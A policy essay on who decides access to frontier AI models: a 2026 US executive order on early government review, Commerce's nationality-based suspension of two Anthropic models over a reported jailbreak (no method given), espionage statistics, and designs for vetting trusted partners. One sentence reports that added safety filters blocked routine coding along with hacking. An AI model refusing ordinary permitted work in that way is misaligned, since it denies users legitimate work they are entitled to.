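The government's new role began on 2 June with a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA identifies as having hacking abilities above a classified threshold. A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before any other partner gets it. The developer may also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", which receive the model early to strengthen their defences. All of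 this is voluntary, and officials can't use the order to create a compulsory licence.

A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks whether a security review needs 30 days or whether that was just the number both sides could accept. If attackers will have an equivalent model in four months, a 30-day review uses up a quarter of the head start for defenders outside the government.

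OpenAI went through a version of this process before officials had worked out the details. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, and accounts differ on who chose them. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the customers, in an article the Los Angeles Times ran as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

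Sending officials a list of customers leaves the choice with OpenAI, whereas asking for their approval gives them a veto. The difference may have been small in practice, because OpenAI was negotiating the model's wider release with the same administration and would probably have dropped any customer that officials disliked. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

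The executive order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government launched in July as Gold Eagle. The order directs it to prevent organisations from duplicating scans, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which to fix first. The week Gold Eagle launched, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relying on two anonymous sources, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the report, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, says Gold Eagle could give the White House a decisive say, so that Glasswing and Daybreak might need its approval for each partner.

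A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies still decide their timing and scope. But a company could control the date and size of a release while officials approved the names on the list.

In August the administration finished the framework for these reviews and showed it to the participating companies, but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During a review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, which is sensible. But it was unclear which organisations would count as trusted partners, or whether any foreign government could.

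CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the rules. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read them. Small security firms therefore can't prepare to meet the rules.

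Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that declines to take part might lose government contracts or its chance to become a trusted partner, even though the order sets no penalty for declining.

By early December, the government's role was clearest in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, whose applicants the company and the government review together. OpenAI and Anthropic publish criteria for their own programmes, but the White House had apparently published none for trusted partners. The deadlines it announced on 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, concern auditors and internal controls, not who gets early access.

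### Two models closed to foreigners

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

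Commerce relied partly on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to a foreign engineer in its California office, US law can treat this as exporting the design to the engineer's home country, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. Under the June order, then, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept using Fable, but a Canadian on a work visa could not.

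The order was also much broader than the danger it named. One of the two legal provisions it cited deals with military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order barred people from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but never the weights or the code. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train an imitation, but the same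 rules exempt finished programs, which a determined engineer can also take apart to reconstruct the original code. The order was easier to defend for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that excluding them could have removed some of the people needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in a few hours. It knows which company pays for an account but not the nationality of each employee. The customer may not know who is using the model either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that sales software, coding tools and automated agents can pass a foreign employee's work to a model. To comply, the pump maker would have had to find every program that calls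 Fable and check the immigration status of everyone who could use those programs.

The government's stated worry was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had reportedly found one in Fable. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed that the research showed no risk unique to Fable.

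Even if Sacks was right about the jailbreak, nationality was an odd test, because the order would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same trick. The best defence of the order is that the government most feared foreign intelligence services, and that export law let it act the same evening without first proving its case. There were also reports that a Chinese group had obtained a model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised this with the company.

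The Commerce Department undid the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. Anthropic also added filters to Fable that blocked some routine coding as well as hacking, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

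The first step had already made access depend on whether a person's institution was approved, rather than on nationality. A Brazilian engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 again, while an American at any other company still could not.

### Does nationality predict betrayal?

The strongest reason to consider nationality is that a government may be able to compel its citizens to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese researcher in London may be honest and careful and have no wish to spy, but officials in Shanghai can still put pressure on her through her parents. Checks on her motives wouldn't detect this danger.

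Foreign birth is linked to a higher risk of spying, though the risk is very low. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people whom the authorities identified as having committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60 per cent were born abroad. The annual chance of being identified as an offender was one in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents and one in 13.1 million for people born in the country, a sixfold difference. Some of that gap may exist because investigators look harder at foreigners, and the count includes crimes such as illegal exports, which often have more to do with money than with loyalty.

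Staff at an AI company are far more attractive to spies than the average resident. Suppose this makes them a thousand times as likely to commit espionage. A company with 1,000 foreign-born and 1,000 native-born employees could then expect a foreign-born spy about every two years and a native-born one about every 13. Dismissing all the foreign-born employees would eliminate most of the risk, but nearly all of them would be innocent. Limiting how many people of any origin can copy the model's weights would reduce the risk from both groups without dismissing anyone.

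The wartime atomic bomb project is a rough test of the same choice. Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, and the other three, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were born in New York. A ban on foreign-born scientists would have excluded Fuchs but not the other three. It would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, and Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor.

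Herbig's study of 209 spies covers only Americans, so it can't show whether foreigners are more dangerous, but all 209 would have passed a citizenship test. An earlier edition found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier offenders to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. This supports asking about relatives and connections abroad, but a rule based on citizenship would not exclude naturalised spies.

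Supporters of a nationality rule have in mind cases like that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took AI secrets. A ban on Chinese nationals in 2019 would have kept him out, along with a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States.

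### What happened under the China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative was close to an experiment in searching for spies by their links to one country. The department launched it in 2018 to stop the theft of American technology, and prosecutors increasingly pursued university scientists for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or grants. In late 2021 *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

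The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants lived in China, where US police couldn't arrest them, and other cases were still in progress. At least one case counted under the initiative involved a real spy. In November 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. But Belgian police had arrested him months before the initiative began.

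Its cases against academics went much worse. Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian who taught engineering in Tennessee, spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a year after his arrest. Chen was an American citizen, so a rule about nationality wouldn't have covered him. Investigators who start with a country can easily move from judging people by citizenship to judging them by ancestry, which is no evidence of whether a government can compel them.

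The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no evidence of bias in the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department treated people with Chinese ties differently.

That impression itself did harm. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not have gone. But Xie's team also found that departures of Chinese-born scientists had risen sharply after 2018, although the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much the initiative contributed.

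A country that excludes a scientist because it suspects he might help a rival can even end up giving that rival his skills. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese scientist and one of the best rocket engineers in the United States, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American missiles during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist, a charge still in dispute, and withdrew his security clearance. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

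A developer would do better to ask how a foreign government could put pressure on a particular person than to judge her by nationality. It could ask whether she has close family in that country, owns property there, or plans to return. US clearance guidelines already treat foreign influence in roughly this way. These questions are more intrusive than checking a passport, and nobody chooses where their parents live, so the answers should affect her access before they affect her employment. For example, she could be allowed to analyse a dangerous model on the company's computers but not to copy it. US law generally forbids employers to reject citizens and most permanent residents because of their citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it.

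Nationality deserves more weight for an organisation than for an individual, for whom it is at most a reason to ask further questions. A company has to obey the laws of the countries where it operates, whatever its managers want, which is why Microsoft now asks what its partners' governments can demand of them.

### What about allies?

For Europe, the United States is the country most able to interfere with access to AI. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, but the June order made no exception for allies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". European leaders met Trump and Amodei at a G7 summit a few days later, but according to RUSI they didn't discuss the order and the meeting ended inconclusively. In August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined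 to comment and Britain didn't respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The United States has good reasons to hesitate before trusting allied governments. An allied ministry may have weaker security than an American one, and the ally's intelligence service may want software flaws for its own use. But much of the world's software is shared, so a German agency that finds and reports a flaw can help protect American hospitals too. Hurel also warns that governments that can't rely on American models may turn to open-weight ones, including Chinese models, and Washington would then have no influence over how they use them.

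An ally could reasonably ask for the same things as any other applicant: a published standard, a date for a decision, and notice before access ends. For defensive work, the United States could require the ally to report every flaw it finds to the software's maker.

### Four possible deciders

The developer, a government, an independent body, or several vetters acting together could each decide who counts as trusted.

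| Decider | Expertise | Incentives | Accountability | Risk of favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best, but can't search intelligence files | Wants customers and fears a scandal | Mostly to investors and customers | May favour big customers and business partners |
| Government | Has intelligence files, but may know little about small defenders | Wants security, and may want the model for its own spies | To courts and legislators, though secrecy weakens both | May reward friends and punish critics |
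| Independent body | Has to hire experts and obtain clearances | Wants to protect its reputation and its funding | Depends on the law or contract that creates it | Low, unless one company or ministry pays for it |
| Several vetters in agreement | Combines different kinds of knowledge | Each can check the others | Can be unclear, since each may blame another | Low, because an applicant needs more than one friend |

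Developers have the clearest conflict of interest, because they sell the access they are restricting. Governments have conflicts too. The NSA decides which models are covered, and the government can then use them before other partners do. The agency also breaks into foreign computers, so it benefits when a model finds a flaw nobody else knows about. It might therefore prefer a short list of partners, even if it is sincerely trying to protect the public.

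Governments also have access to intelligence that developers lack. If a security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, the evidence is probably classified. A government can warn developers about such a firm without choosing everyone else on the list.

Some policy researchers have proposed that the government go further and run a federal programme of differential access, which would find important defenders and arrange access for them. The June order moves in this direction by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such organisations are rarely good customers, so a developer might overlook them. The two programmers who maintain the image library could also benefit, if an official realised how many hospital computers use it. But officials could also use the programme to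 reward political supporters, so it would need published criteria even more than a company does.

### Was Anthropic treated fairly?

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows why government favouritism is a realistic worry. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on using its models in autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. That spring the government also removed Collin Burns as head of the federal office that tests AI models, four days after he started. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he used to work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

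The June order therefore looked to some people like another punishment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that colleagues who had argued for giving the company a chance now regretted it. That complaint is about the administration's relationship with the company, which would be a poor reason to restrict a model.

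Some evidence points the other way. The official also said that Anthropic had known about the risk of a jailbreak and released the model anyway, which is a legitimate complaint if true. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with it, to limit GPT-5.6 too. But OpenAI negotiated a limited release in advance, while Anthropic had to shut down models that people were already using. The government published neither its standard nor its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of this difference in treatment came from the evidence and how much from the feud.

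Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in court, and a federal judge called it "Orwellian". But two lawsuits were still open in May, and litigation continued in late June, more than three months after the designation. A defender with a four-month head start would have lost most of it by then. Anthropic is also rich, and the Pentagon had made a formal decision that a judge could examine. A small firm left off an unpublished list has neither advantage, and the executive order, by its own terms, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

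Export controls are even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted them from the usual court review. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, which often leaves a court with little to decide. The lawsuits show that a company can sometimes get a hearing, but they are poor evidence that an ordinary applicant could correct a mistake in time.

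### Requiring more than one vote

Sharing the decision among several vetters could make both mistakes and favouritism less likely, depending on how many have to agree. Suppose three vetters judge independently, and each admits 90 per cent of honest applicants and 20 per cent of impostors. If two of the three must agree, the panel admits about 97 per cent of honest applicants and 10 per cent of impostors. Requiring all three to agree reduces those figures to about 73 per cent and 1 per cent.

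| Rule | Honest applicants admitted | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One vetter decides | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of the three can admit | 99.9% | 49% |
| Two of the three must agree | 97% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.8% |

A majority of three vetters does better than a single vetter on both counts. Requiring all three to agree keeps out nearly every impostor, but it also turns away more than a quarter of honest applicants and lets a single hostile official exclude a company. That might be acceptable for model weights, which nobody can take back once they are shared, but a majority seems better for hosted access.

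The figures are too optimistic if the vetters rely on the same evidence, as Britain and the United States did with Fuchs. Giving each vetter a different job would help. The developer could judge whether an applicant is competent and has a real use for the model, and the government could check its intelligence files and object within a fixed time. An independent body could settle their disagreements. It would need a few staff with security clearances and a budget that neither side could cut.

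### Reasons, appeals and impostors

Whoever decides, an applicant can correct a mistake only if it knows the criteria, learns why it failed, and can ask someone else to review the decision. The European Union already publishes the legal basis for one kind of access. Its AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation. A company can argue that a demand goes beyond what the Act allows, which would be much harder if the framework were secret.

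Published criteria help impostors prepare, but the damage depends on how hard each criterion is to fake. An impostor who learns that applicants need ten years of cited work has no quick way to get it, but one who learns that reviewers call back any applicant with a newly registered web address would buy an older address.

Those who decide whom to trust should publish their requirements but keep their methods of detecting lies secret. The US government does roughly this with security clearances, publishing its 13 guidelines but not its investigators' leads. Keeping the requirements secret would hinder honest applicants without connections more than well-connected impostors, who can ask a friend at a company that has seen the requirements.

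Reasons are harder to give when the evidence comes from a spy or a tapped telephone. In some court cases, Britain appoints special advocates, lawyers with security clearances who can see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. They usually can't discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation. The United States partly solved the problem for its no-fly list after a judge ruled in 2014 that the list's complaints process was unconstitutional. If Americans complain after an airline refuses to let them board, the government now tells them whether they are on the list and, where it can, gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons. A rejected security firm could at least learn from a similar summary whether the problem was its owner, its security or its line of work.

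Appeals also give impostors a second chance. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, a vetter with the error rates above admits 891 honest applicants and 2 impostors at the first review. If the other 107 applicants appeal to a second, independent vetter who is just as accurate, that vetter admits another 89 honest applicants and between one and two impostors. About one in 57 applicants admitted on appeal is an impostor, compared with about one in 450 admitted the first time.

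The 89 extra defenders may well be worth that risk, but a developer shouldn't treat the two groups alike. It could start people who win an appeal in a lower tier with closer monitoring and move them up after a few months. It should also set a deadline for deciding appeals. With a head start of four to seven months, a three-week appeal can still leave the two programmers time to repair their library, but a six-month appeal will probably end after attackers have the same model.
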